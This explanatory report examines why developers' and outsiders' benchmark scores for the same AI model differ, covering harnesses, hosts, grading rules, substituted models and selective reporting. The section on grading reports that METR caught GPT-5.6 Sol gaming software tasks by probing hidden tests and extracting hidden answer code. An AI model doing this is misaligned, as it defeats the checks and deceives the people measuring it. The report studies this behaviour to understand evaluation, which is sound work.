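# Do AI developers' evaluations of the same model disagree, and do the differences favour the evaluator?

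## What counts as the same model, and what would make a difference directional

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports two scores for OpenAI's new model on the same benchmark of puzzle games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The two runs used different software around the model, and OpenAI advertised the higher figure.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. When a company launches a model, it publishes the model's scores on a few dozen benchmarks, and other organisations run many of the same tests. A first-party result is one that the model's developer reports, and a third-party result is one that anyone else produces. The two often differ. The scores matter commercially because a place at the top of a leaderboard can win customers and help with hiring, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation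 metrics*. Companies and outsiders also run safety evaluations. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, some of these measure what a model could do in fields such as hacking or biology, where a high score may lead the developer to restrict the model, and others look for bad conduct such as lying, which may delay a release.

### How a score comes about

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and its developer saves many versions of them during training. Each saved version is a checkpoint, and two models sold under the same name may be different checkpoints. In a footnote to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI explains that "GPT-5.6 Sol" in its tables means the version it offers to programmers and in its work products, and that the version in the ordinary chat window is "slightly different". A more serious dispute arose in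 2025, when critics accused Meta of publishing scores for its Llama 4 model from an internal version unavailable to the public. Meta denied it, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said that the company had "fudged" the results, Forlini recalls.

A single checkpoint can behave like two models, because developers add safeguards that block some requests. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI switched off the safeguards when it tested Astra on this benchmark, and reported a score of 100%. The version it put on sale refuses such work, so a customer who ran the same test would presumably get a far lower score, and neither score would be a mistake.

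Evaluators also reach the model in different ways. A developer can use its own machines, while most outsiders send their questions over the internet to the developer's service or to a hosting company. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, tested several open models (those whose weights anyone can download) on different hosts and found that every model's score varied with the host. Some hosts cut answers short, and others returned error messages, which Epoch counted as wrong answers. One host never received the instruction for how long the model should reason, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same. Hosts may also store the weights at reduced numerical precision to save money, which can make the model worse without any visible sign.

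The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that sends the model prompts, supplies tools and memory, and collects its answers. For a multiple-choice exam, it is little more than a template for the question. It matters much more when the model has to work through a long task with tools. Epoch AI estimated that changing the harness alone affects results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model.

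Elicitation is the effort an evaluator puts into getting the model's best performance, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing budget. Extra attempts alone can raise a score considerably. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, when OpenAI allowed it one try, and 99.2% when it allowed four. OpenAI also states that its published scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across the available settings for how long the model reasons. That is a fair way to measure a model's best performance, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate it. If six settings were equally good and each score had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be about 2.5 points too high on average.

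A known remedy is for evaluators to tune their prompts and settings on one part of a test, typically 70 to 80% of the questions, and report the score on questions they did not use for tuning. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this. It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union.

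Evaluators then grade the answers. Software can check a multiple-choice letter or run a program to see whether it works. For free-form answers, evaluators often use a judge model, an AI model that grades another model's output, and the choice of judge can shift the score. On HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, OpenAI itself ran the Claude models of its competitor Anthropic and graded their answers with its own GPT-5.4.

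Reporting is the last stage at which a result can change, after the testing is over. Forlini compared archived copies of the Astra announcement from its first hours. The hallucination rate listed for Astra on an internal test fell from 4.2% to 2% and later returned to 4.2%. The score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a set of very hard mathematics problems dropped from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Some edits went the other way, with two Claude models gaining between one and two points on the medical benchmark. OpenAI said that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points" depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run. Noise of that size could account for most of the edits, but a fall of nearly ten points would require either a very small test or a change in how it was run.

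Strictly speaking, two evaluators have tested the same model only if they used the same checkpoint with the same safeguards, served in the same way. An outsider who knows only the product name usually cannot confirm any of this. Even if the model was the same, the evaluators may have measured different things if they used different harnesses or allowed different numbers of attempts.

### Who runs the tests

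Kumari reported in November 2026, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that much of the safety testing still takes place inside the companies. The developer can test unreleased checkpoints, turn safeguards off and use as much computing time as it likes, which no one else can match.

Developers also publish figures for their rivals' models, but these come from various sources, so two columns in the same table sometimes show results from different evaluators. In the Astra announcement, the Claude results on the medical test came from OpenAI's runs, those on a computer-use test came from the benchmark's official leaderboard, and those on a design test reflect changes to the test that Anthropic had described in its documentation.

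The owner of a benchmark, such as ARC Prize, chooses the standard harness and can keep some questions secret so that no developer can train on them.

Outside evaluators also include firms that the developer pays. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture in September 2026 to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, said in one of its reports that it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team the sort of access its employees have.

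Governments run their own institutes. Britain's, UK AISI, argues that third-party evaluations will often have legitimacy because the evaluator is independent and has no conflict of interest. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, makes the more modest claim that outside assessments can confirm a company's claims, add an independent method and supply expertise the company lacks.

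### Scatter, strictness and direction

In measurement science, a result is repeatable if the same evaluator gets it again with the same setup, and reproducible if another evaluator gets it. AI testing has trouble with both. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the American standards agency NIST seeking comments by March 2026, described consistent practices for reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

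We should not expect two laboratories' scores to agree more closely than scores from repeated runs at one laboratory. Epoch AI tested gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, with various prompts and settings. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs of a single setup varied over a similar range. If each answer were an independent draw with a 77% chance of being right, the standard error of the score would be √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 points, and two runs would differ by more than 4 points roughly one time in three. This is an upper limit on the variation between repeated runs on the same questions, because a model gets some questions right or wrong every time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that outputs vary even when the randomness in the model's choice of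 words is set to its lowest level, partly because of how a host processes many customers' requests together.

The same guidance advises outside evaluators to check early on that their scores are broadly consistent with the developer's, and to investigate large discrepancies, because a faulty connection to the model could be the cause. This is sensible, but it means that an outsider who gets a much lower score than the developer will look for an error and perhaps fix one, while an outsider who happens to match the developer's score may stop looking. Some of the agreement between published scores could come from this uneven checking, which complicates the idea of reproducing a result.

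Suppose laboratories A and B each test both companies' models. A reports 80 for its own model and 70 for B's, while B reports 75 for A's model and 65 for its own. A's scores are five points higher for both models, perhaps because it allows more attempts, but both laboratories find A's model ten points ahead. If A instead reports 80 for its own model and 65 for B's, while B reports 75 for A's and 70 for its own, A's model leads by fifteen points in A's tests and by five in B's. Each model then scores higher when its own developer runs the test.

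A difference between evaluators' results is directional if it tends to favour the evaluator's interests. The second pattern meets that definition if it holds up over many cases. One instance proves little, since scatter of the size Epoch AI found could produce those numbers by chance. The relevant measure is the own-model effect, which is how much better a model scores when its own developer tests it, after adjusting for how generously each evaluator scores all models.

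Differences between evaluations can be directional, favouring the evaluator, without anyone cheating. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a case from about five weeks before Astra's launch. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move in a game and dropped the oldest moves once the record of play grew too long. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and its products summarise old material instead of deleting it. When its staff restored both features, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Any customer could use these features, but OpenAI's staff were the most likely to notice that they were missing.

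They say they started looking for faults in the test because the low score puzzled them. A company has good reason to do this when its own model scores badly, and much less reason when a competitor's does. If every developer behaves this way, each will fix the errors that lower its own scores and leave many of those that lower other developers' scores, even if all of them are honest.

Lack of time can produce a gap that looks directional but isn't. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, got four working days with Astra before its release, though under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary. Hurried work may well miss things a model can do. But if every developer gives equally short notice, the outsider will underrate all their models alike. Anyone who looked only at Astra would see the developer's score above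 the outsider's and might suspect favouritism, even though the gap came from the outsider's lack of time.

### Which results a developer gains from

To call a difference directional one has to know which direction would help the evaluator, and that depends on the test.

| What the test measures | Own model | Rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, such as coding or mathematics | Gains from a high score | Gains from a low score |
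| Misbehaviour, such as deceiving users or exceeding instructions | Gains from a low rate | Gains from a high rate |
| Dangerous capability, such as hacking | Mixed: a low score avoids restrictions, a high one advertises power | Mixed: a high score invites restrictions on the rival, a low one makes its model look weak |

The Astra announcement has examples of all three rows. OpenAI advertised record scores in mathematics and coding. It also reported that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases on a hacking test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. On dangerous capability, it presented the perfect ExploitBench score as an achievement and acknowledged that Astra's hacking ability had reached the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety rules, which called for stronger safeguards.

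Weak elicitation, in the bottom row, lowers the score on any test, which makes bias harder to identify. A developer that wants to look good will try hard to get a high score on a coding benchmark. A developer that wants to avoid restrictions has a reason to try less hard on a hacking test, and an outsider's higher score would then expose the bias. So a developer's score above everyone else's could be self-serving on the coding benchmark but a sign of thoroughness on the hacking test.

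### Three explanations

Writers at Epoch AI, OpenAI, and Vincent Sunn Chen, a benchmark researcher at Snorkel AI, attribute the disagreements mainly to differences in how tests are run, including the host, harness, settings and grading. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, evaluation researchers at Stanford, told Forlini they suspect that developers' published results favour their own models, because a company can rerun a test under different conditions until the number suits its marketing. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argue that outside evaluators have interests too, since many depend on AI companies or their investors for money and staff.

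## The view that results differ because tests are run differently

On this view, the gap between a developer's score and an outsider's comes mostly from ordinary technical choices, and favouritism isn't needed to explain it. If that is right, these choices must change scores by as much as the disputed gaps, and a gap should shrink when an outsider copies the developer's setup. There is plenty of evidence for the first and some for the second.

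### Prompts, temperature and chance

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The questions and their four options are fixed, so evaluators can vary only the wording around them and a few settings. Epoch AI compared four public programs for running the test and found different instructions and different temperatures (the temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words). One program uses a temperature of 0, while two others, both from OpenAI, use 0.5 and 1.0. The older OpenAI program also sends some Claude models a long set of background instructions but sends none to reasoning models.

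Prompts and temperature settings seem to matter little for a modern model on a simple test. Epoch AI tested gpt-oss with various prompts and temperatures and got averages of 74% to 80%, which did not differ by a statistically significant amount. South Korea's AI safety institute varied only the temperature in a test of agents, which are models that work through a task in steps using tools. It tried 11 temperatures between 0 and 1, with five runs at each, and found no significant change in how often the agent behaved safely (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

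Chance has a larger effect, and its size can be calculated. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

A score of 85% on 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198), or about 2.5 points. The score will fall within two standard errors (5 points) of the model's true rate roughly 95% of the time.

This figure combines two kinds of luck. The formula treats the 198 questions as a random draw from a large pool of similar questions, and a different draw might have been easier. Apart from that, the model may get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. Write pᵢ for the model's chance of answering question i correctly. The squared standard error then splits into two parts:

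p(1 − p)/n = (variance of pᵢ across questions)/n + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/n.

The first part comes from which questions were drawn, and the second from rerunning the test. Suppose a model always answers 70% of the questions correctly, always misses 10%, and has a 75% chance on each of the remaining 20%, for an average of 85%. The draw of questions contributes an error of about 2.1 points and rerunning contributes about 1.4. The squares of these two errors add up to the square of the 2.5 above.

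When two laboratories use the same 198 questions, the choice of questions affects both equally, so chance differences between their scores come only from the 1.4 points of variation between runs. In this example, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. Epoch AI says that evaluators usually run a benchmark like this 8 to 32 times and average the scores. With eight runs each, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 0.7. If two laboratories that each ran the test once are three points apart, chance is enough to explain the gap, but a three-point gap between two eight-run averages would need another cause. Repeating the test does not reduce the 2.1 points of variation from the choice of questions, which matters to a reader who wants to know how the model does on science questions in general.

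Epoch AI also reports that developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond match those from independent runs. If the view is right, they should match, because the test's setup leaves so little room for differences. But the test is also one of the easiest for an outsider to rerun, which weakens the match as evidence against favouritism. A developer that wanted to flatter its model would presumably do so on a test that is harder to check.

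### Harnesses on programming tests

Programming tests leave much more room for differences in how they are run. On SWE-bench Verified, a model has to find and fix a fault in a large body of code, and the harness determines which tools it has and how it can search. Epoch AI claims that performance on this test depends as much on the harness as on the model's own ability. Its scores for GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking varied by 11 and 15 points respectively when it switched between three harnesses. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* puts the full range of results for the two models at about 55% to 72%.

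The best-known dispute of this kind was over o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 48.9% of the problems. The Decoder reported that Alejandro Cuadron, an AI researcher, ran the test and got about 30%. OpenAI had used a harness called Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed procedure, while Cuadron used OpenHands, which lets the model choose its next step. In Cuadron's runs, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 53%, and a much cheaper model from DeepSeek did about as well as o1.

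Cuadron said that OpenHands was considered the gold standard when OpenAI ran its tests, and that OpenAI chose not to use it. He suspected that a rigid procedure might suit models that have memorised solutions, but this is a conjecture that neither score tests. A simpler explanation is that o1 repaired code well when told which steps to take but planned the steps poorly, in which case both scores were correct. The 19-point gap is larger than either effect Epoch AI measured on newer models, but Epoch AI also says harnesses matter most for weaker models, so the gap is consistent with its findings. Logan Kilpatrick, who had recently left OpenAI for Google, called for more openness about testing but said he did not suspect deliberate deception.

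Nobody in that dispute reran o1 with OpenAI's harness and settings to see whether the gap closed. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran a similar test on later models. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* covers three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on another programming benchmark. With a generic harness that offers only a command line, the full-sized model solved 50.5% of the problems, the "mini" version 38.3% and the "nano" version 37.4%. With Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, they solved 54.7%, 50.7% and 52.1%, compared with the 57.7%, 54.4% and 52.4% that OpenAI had reported.

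The shortfall against OpenAI's figures was between 7 and 16 points with the generic harness and between 0.3 and 3.7 points with OpenAI's own. Most of the gap disappeared when CAIS used OpenAI's harness, which is good support for this view. The remaining gap favours OpenAI in all three cases, but three cases are very few and differences this small could be noise. In CAIS's Codex runs, the smallest model beat the middle one, which suggests that a point or two means little here.

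The computer that runs the model's code can also change a score, though usually by less. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of trouble with its infrastructure, and Epoch AI used 484, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. If a model solves 70% of 477 problems and would have failed all the missing ones, its score on the full set would be 66.8%, so omissions of this size can't explain a large gap. A faulty environment can change a score more. IQuest-Coder, a small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench because its test environment apparently contained each project's later history, including the repairs, which the model looked up.

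### The route to the model

Some evaluators get lower scores because of the programming interface they use to run the model. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface instead of the older one that most companies imitate. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 points between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, where the model deals with a simulated customer.

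The choice of host matters even more with open models. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on GLM-4.6 through 15 hosts. According to The Decoder, the score was about 80% with the best host and below 40% with the worst. GPQA Diamond is also the test on which prompts and temperature made no detectable difference.

The 40-point spread is somewhat exaggerated because it includes requests that still failed after up to three retries. Epoch AI normally makes sure that no such errors remain in the model scores it publishes. A careful evaluator would see a much smaller spread, but finding and fixing the errors takes time, which is short when a model has just come out. Epoch AI found that hosts did noticeably worse with the recent GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3, and says such bugs tend to get fixed after a release.

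Nearly all these faults lower a score. A developer that runs its own model on its own machines avoids most of them, so in the first weeks after a launch outsiders will tend to get lower scores than the developer, whatever anyone's motives. A gap that always favours the developer is therefore compatible with this view, at least for open models.

### Two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The same organisation produced both GPT-6 Astra scores at the start of this report, 62.7% and 99.9%, and they differ by more than most disputed results do.

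ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. Each turn, the harness sends the model a description of the screen, and the model replies with an action. The model has no memory between these requests, so its only information about earlier turns is what the harness sends back to it.

ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model write notes and choose which ones to keep for the rest of the game, but the private reasoning behind each move does not carry over. Astra compensated by writing very dense notes in a sort of algebraic shorthand that recorded where the objects were, what the rules seemed to be and which steps of a plan remained.

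The Provider Adapter harness works differently after each move. It keeps the model's reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and returns it with the next request. When the record grows too long, it uses a feature called compaction, which condenses the earlier material so that the model can go on using it. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at each of its six settings for reasoning effort:

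| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (nearest $100) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

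The two advertised scores come from different rows. With effort matched, the gap is 36 points at max and 45 at high. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at max effort.

The better scores also cost less in every row, because a model that keeps its reasoning doesn't have to work out the game again at every turn. OpenAI had already found in July that retained reasoning and compaction cut GPT-5.6 Sol's output to about a sixth. For Astra, ARC Prize counted 49% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on the games that Astra solved with both harnesses.

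ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the one that allows comparison. Every company's model gets the same minimal interface and all the information needed to solve the game, and has to select for itself what to remember. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. OpenAI argues that a test without retained reasoning measures a product nobody uses.

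Both arguments have merit, but they differ over whether memory belongs to the model or to the software around it, which no measurement can settle. The Standard harness is identical for everyone, but it hurts models trained to depend on their retained reasoning more than others. The Provider Adapter removes that handicap, but each company's model may then run with different software. The effect is not limited to OpenAI. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* mentions that Nvidia built a harness with which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on this benchmark, cleared every level.

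Many reports mistakenly compared scores from different harnesses, setting Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did the same. Astra's score on the Standard harness was 62.7%. ARC Prize now plans to publish and label both results for each model.

### What counts as a correct answer

Evaluators can disagree even about a single set of outputs. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of over 100 software tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

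Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same harness. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task does not allow. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

METR's standard practice of marking such attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, about 24 times the first figure. METR made all three calculations from the same set of attempts by the same model.

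The estimates vary so much because they depend heavily on a few long tasks. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, several of those tasks had no data left, and the 95% confidence interval around the 71-hour estimate was 13 to 11,400 hours. Even the standard estimate had an interval of 5 to 40 hours. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It also says that a harness's prompts and a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might have had fewer doubtful attempts to classify.

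Each rule is defensible. A customer who asked for working software and got a trick would call that a failure. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so marking every trick as a failure could understate its ability. That matters if the test is meant to find out how dangerous the model could be.

Software that reads answers can cause similar trouble without any cheating. *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure* (Cao, Gang and Veluri, 2026) examines FLARE, a suite of finance tests in which a program has to find the model's chosen label in its text. Suppose the permitted labels are listed in the order "positive", "negative", "neutral", and the model writes that a sentence is neutral because it contains nothing positive. FLARE's program takes the first label in the list that appears anywhere in the text, so it records "positive". FLARE's developers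 adapted it from a program that takes whichever label comes earliest in the text, which would record "neutral".

When Cao and colleagues applied both rules to identical outputs, accuracy differed by up to 42 percentage points. On a set of 970 sentences from financial news, always guessing the most common label would score 59.5%. Four of the seven models scored below this under one rule and above it under the other. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and larger models may well state their answers more clearly.

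If an output contains only one permitted label, any rule that picks a permitted label from the output must pick that one. Two such rules can therefore differ in accuracy by no more than the share of outputs that contain two or more permitted labels. An evaluator can count these outputs without knowing the correct answers.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 10 models and reported both the largest and the median effects of many faults. In the most striking case, a benchmark's software cut off models' output at the first line break. Qwen3.6, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, produced a line break before reaching its answer and so returned nothing. Letting it finish, and removing the reasoning before looking for the answer, raised its score by 85.9 points.

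Some faults had little effect on most models. The choice of answer-reading rule changed one model's score by up to 79.7 points, but the median affected model's score by only 1.3. The way of prompting changed scores by up to 40 points, with a median of 7. Other faults had large effects wherever they appeared. One prompt-formatting fault affected four of the 10 models, and the median gap between these and comparable models was 81.3 points. When Berriche and colleagues ran everything through one standard harness, nine of the 10 models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark.

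Differences in setup thus change scores by anywhere from a point or two to most of the scale. The largest effects should be the easiest to catch, because a near-zero score from a capable model is almost certainly caused by a bug. But someone still has to check, and the model's developer is the most likely to do so.

### When a different model answers

Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a rarer problem, because some of the answers they collected came from another model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Anthropic's safeguards screened every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or the engineering of AI models. Anthropic's own applications sent flagged prompts to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 to answer. They recorded the switch only in a separate log, so evaluators who didn't search the logs would not have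 known about it. Evaluators who sent their questions directly to Anthropic's service got a refusal instead, and could either count it as a failure or have Opus 4.8 try the question.

Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful work, published Fable 5's results both with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and with refusals counted as failures. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's GPQA Diamond score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. Opus 4.8 had therefore earned about 38 of the 93 points credited to Fable 5. On Vals AI's overall index, the score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of those tasks set off the safeguards.

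Other evaluators chose differently. Artificial Analysis, which publishes a widely used ranking, included the substitute answers, about 8% of the total, and placed Fable 5 first. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported separately that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 22.0% of all tasks, including those where Opus 4.8 helped. ARC Prize did not run its verified tests because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and ARC Prize would not hand over its secret questions.

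None of these evaluators did anything unusual. A score that includes refusals reflects what a customer can expect from the product. A score on only the unflagged questions is closer to what the model can do, although their difficulty differs from that of the full test. Because Anthropic could test the model without its safeguards and outsiders could not, a gap between their results would be unavoidable.

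### Two institutes with no product to sell

If setup alone can produce large gaps between results, such gaps should also appear between evaluators who gain nothing from a high or low score. Government institutes come closest to this, and their international network has run joint tests.

In the third of these exercises, the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information mainly compared graders. Singapore's institute ran two models as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and staff at the various institutes and two judge models then marked the results. Seah and colleagues found that the human markers and the first judge model disagreed on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, about whether the agent had passed. For the second judge, the range was 23% to 41%. The judge models were usually more lenient than the human markers, but in Mandarin both were stricter. Some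 of the disagreements were over ambiguous cases. For example, when an agent started on a harmful request and then paused to ask a question, the human markers failed it, but some judge models passed it because it had not finished the job.

Institutes in Singapore and South Korea went further in June 2026 and ran the same tests separately. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents leak private information during routine office work, such as summarising a meeting for outsiders without passing on internal remarks about suing them. Each institute wrote six scenarios, and both ran all 12 on the same three models, 10 times each, with the same marking criteria and judge model. But each built its own software. In Singapore's version, the simulated user talked to the agent directly, while in Korea's the agent had to call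 the user as a tool. The limits on run length also differed.

The table gives the share of runs in which the agent met every criterion for both correctness and safety:

| Scenarios written by | Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
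| Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs agree to within 5 points, and the sixth is 23 points apart. With 60 runs on each side, the standard error of that difference is about 9 points, so chance alone would seldom produce it, although a large gap is more likely when it is the largest of six. The gap comes from task completion, not data leaks. Model B completed every part of the task in 35 of Singapore's runs but only 21 of Korea's, while it handled the data safely in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's.

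Part of the remaining disagreement arises because Singapore left out 17 runs on the Korean scenarios that had hit its limit before finishing. Korea had no such runs. If those 17 runs count as failures, Singapore's rates for the three models become 20.0%, 33.3% and 16.7%, and every gap on the Korean scenarios falls below 2 points.

The ranking also differed between the two countries' runs. Model B met the largest share of individual correctness criteria on the Korean scenarios in Singapore's runs, and Model A met the largest share in Korea's. The largest gap between the runs on this measure was 15.5 points, for Model C.

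Baek and colleagues deliberately kept the two systems different, so two evaluators who tried to copy each other would probably agree more closely. But the institutes shared their criteria and judge model, which is more than a company and an outsider usually share. A gap of 10 or even 20 points between a developer and an outsider on an agent test is therefore weak evidence of favouritism. A similar gap on GPQA Diamond would be much harder to explain by differences in setup, unless a bad host or many refusals had distorted one of the runs.

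### Who chooses the setup

Variations in test setup explain the size of the differences well, but they explain the direction much less well, because developers choose their own setups. OpenAI picked Agentless for o1 when a harness that gave a far lower score was available, and it put the 99.9% for Astra at the top of its announcement instead of the 62.7%. The dispute over its o3 model on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, also raised the question of whether the developer had made choices that favoured its own model.

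OpenAI changed the ARC-AGI-3 score it reported for Astra before launch, which shows how easy such choices are. TNW reports that the draft announcement sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches the Provider Adapter score at the max setting. The published announcement gave 99.9%, which matches the score at the high setting. Both scores are genuine and the difference is trivial, but OpenAI was also free to choose the harness, which made a difference of 37 points.

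A developer has an innocent reason to test with its own harness, since its customers will use it. The setup that gives the model its best score can also be the most informative one for a buyer, so an outsider can't infer a motive from the choice. Large setup effects make innocent gaps more likely, but they also give a company more to gain by choosing a favourable setup, so they are weaker evidence against favouritism than they first seem. If companies chose setups without regard to the result, their scores should fall below outsiders' about as often as above, after accounting for faulty connections and missing features. Testing this would require averages over many matched pairs of scores.

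## The view that developers' published results favour their own models

A developer can get a flattering score without falsifying anything, by testing its model under favourable conditions or by running many tests and publishing only the best result. Stanford researchers Reuel and Hardy suspect companies of doing this. Forlini says the industry's slang for it is "benchmaxxing".

Nobody involved has to be dishonest. Companies have answered most of the specific accusations, and some of their answers are good.

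### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished, very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI assembled with money from OpenAI. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI used it to present o3, a reasoning model it had not yet released. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that every product on the market scored below 2%, and that o3 had scored over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it was allowed a great deal of computing power to answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* gives the exact figure as 25.2%.

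Outsiders could not check this at the time. According to The Decoder, Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote that he believed OpenAI had reported the result accurately, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems it was holding back for that purpose.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that on 18 April Epoch AI published its own tests, in which the released model solved about 10% of the problems. That was about 15 percentage points below OpenAI's result. Chance can't explain the gap, which is roughly four times its standard error. OpenAI had used 180 problems and Epoch used 290, so the standard errors of their results were about 3.2 and 1.8 points.

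Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems. The selection probably explains only part of the gap. To score 25.2% on 180 problems, o3 must have solved about 45 of them. If the larger set included those 45 and the released model could still solve them, that model would have scored at least 15.5%, even if it had failed every problem Epoch added.

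The models differed as well. ARC Prize, which had tested a version of o3 before its release, said that the public o3 was a different model tuned for chat and product use, and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, confirmed much of this on a livestream, saying that the company had made the released model cheaper, faster and more useful for everyday work, and that its benchmark results might therefore differ.

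OpenAI's best defence is that it had already published a lower figure. According to a report on the news site BusinessGhana, OpenAI's December results included a lower-bound score that matched the one Epoch later found. Chen also mentioned the computing settings in the same sentence as the 25% score, so an attentive viewer could have worked out that it was an upper limit and that a customer might get a much lower score.

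The comparison with other companies is harder to defend. According to Fortune (2025), the figure of under 2% for other models, such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, came from Epoch AI. OpenAI therefore compared its own model, run with exceptional computing power, with models that Epoch AI had tested, presumably without that much power. At its lower score, o3 solved about five times as many problems as its competitors, and at its higher score more than twelve times as many. It was far ahead either way, but OpenAI's choice of headline figure made the lead look larger.

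### Publishing the best of several scores

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good configurations of a model, and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the developer publishes the highest score, that score will overstate the model's performance by about 2.3 points on average, even though the developer ran all ten tests honestly.

To see where the 2.3 comes from, assume that the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. Write Φ(z) for the chance that one score comes out no more than z standard deviations above the true level. The chance that all n scores stay below that mark is Φ(z)ⁿ. Taking the derivative gives the distribution of the highest score, and its average, in standard deviations above the true level, is

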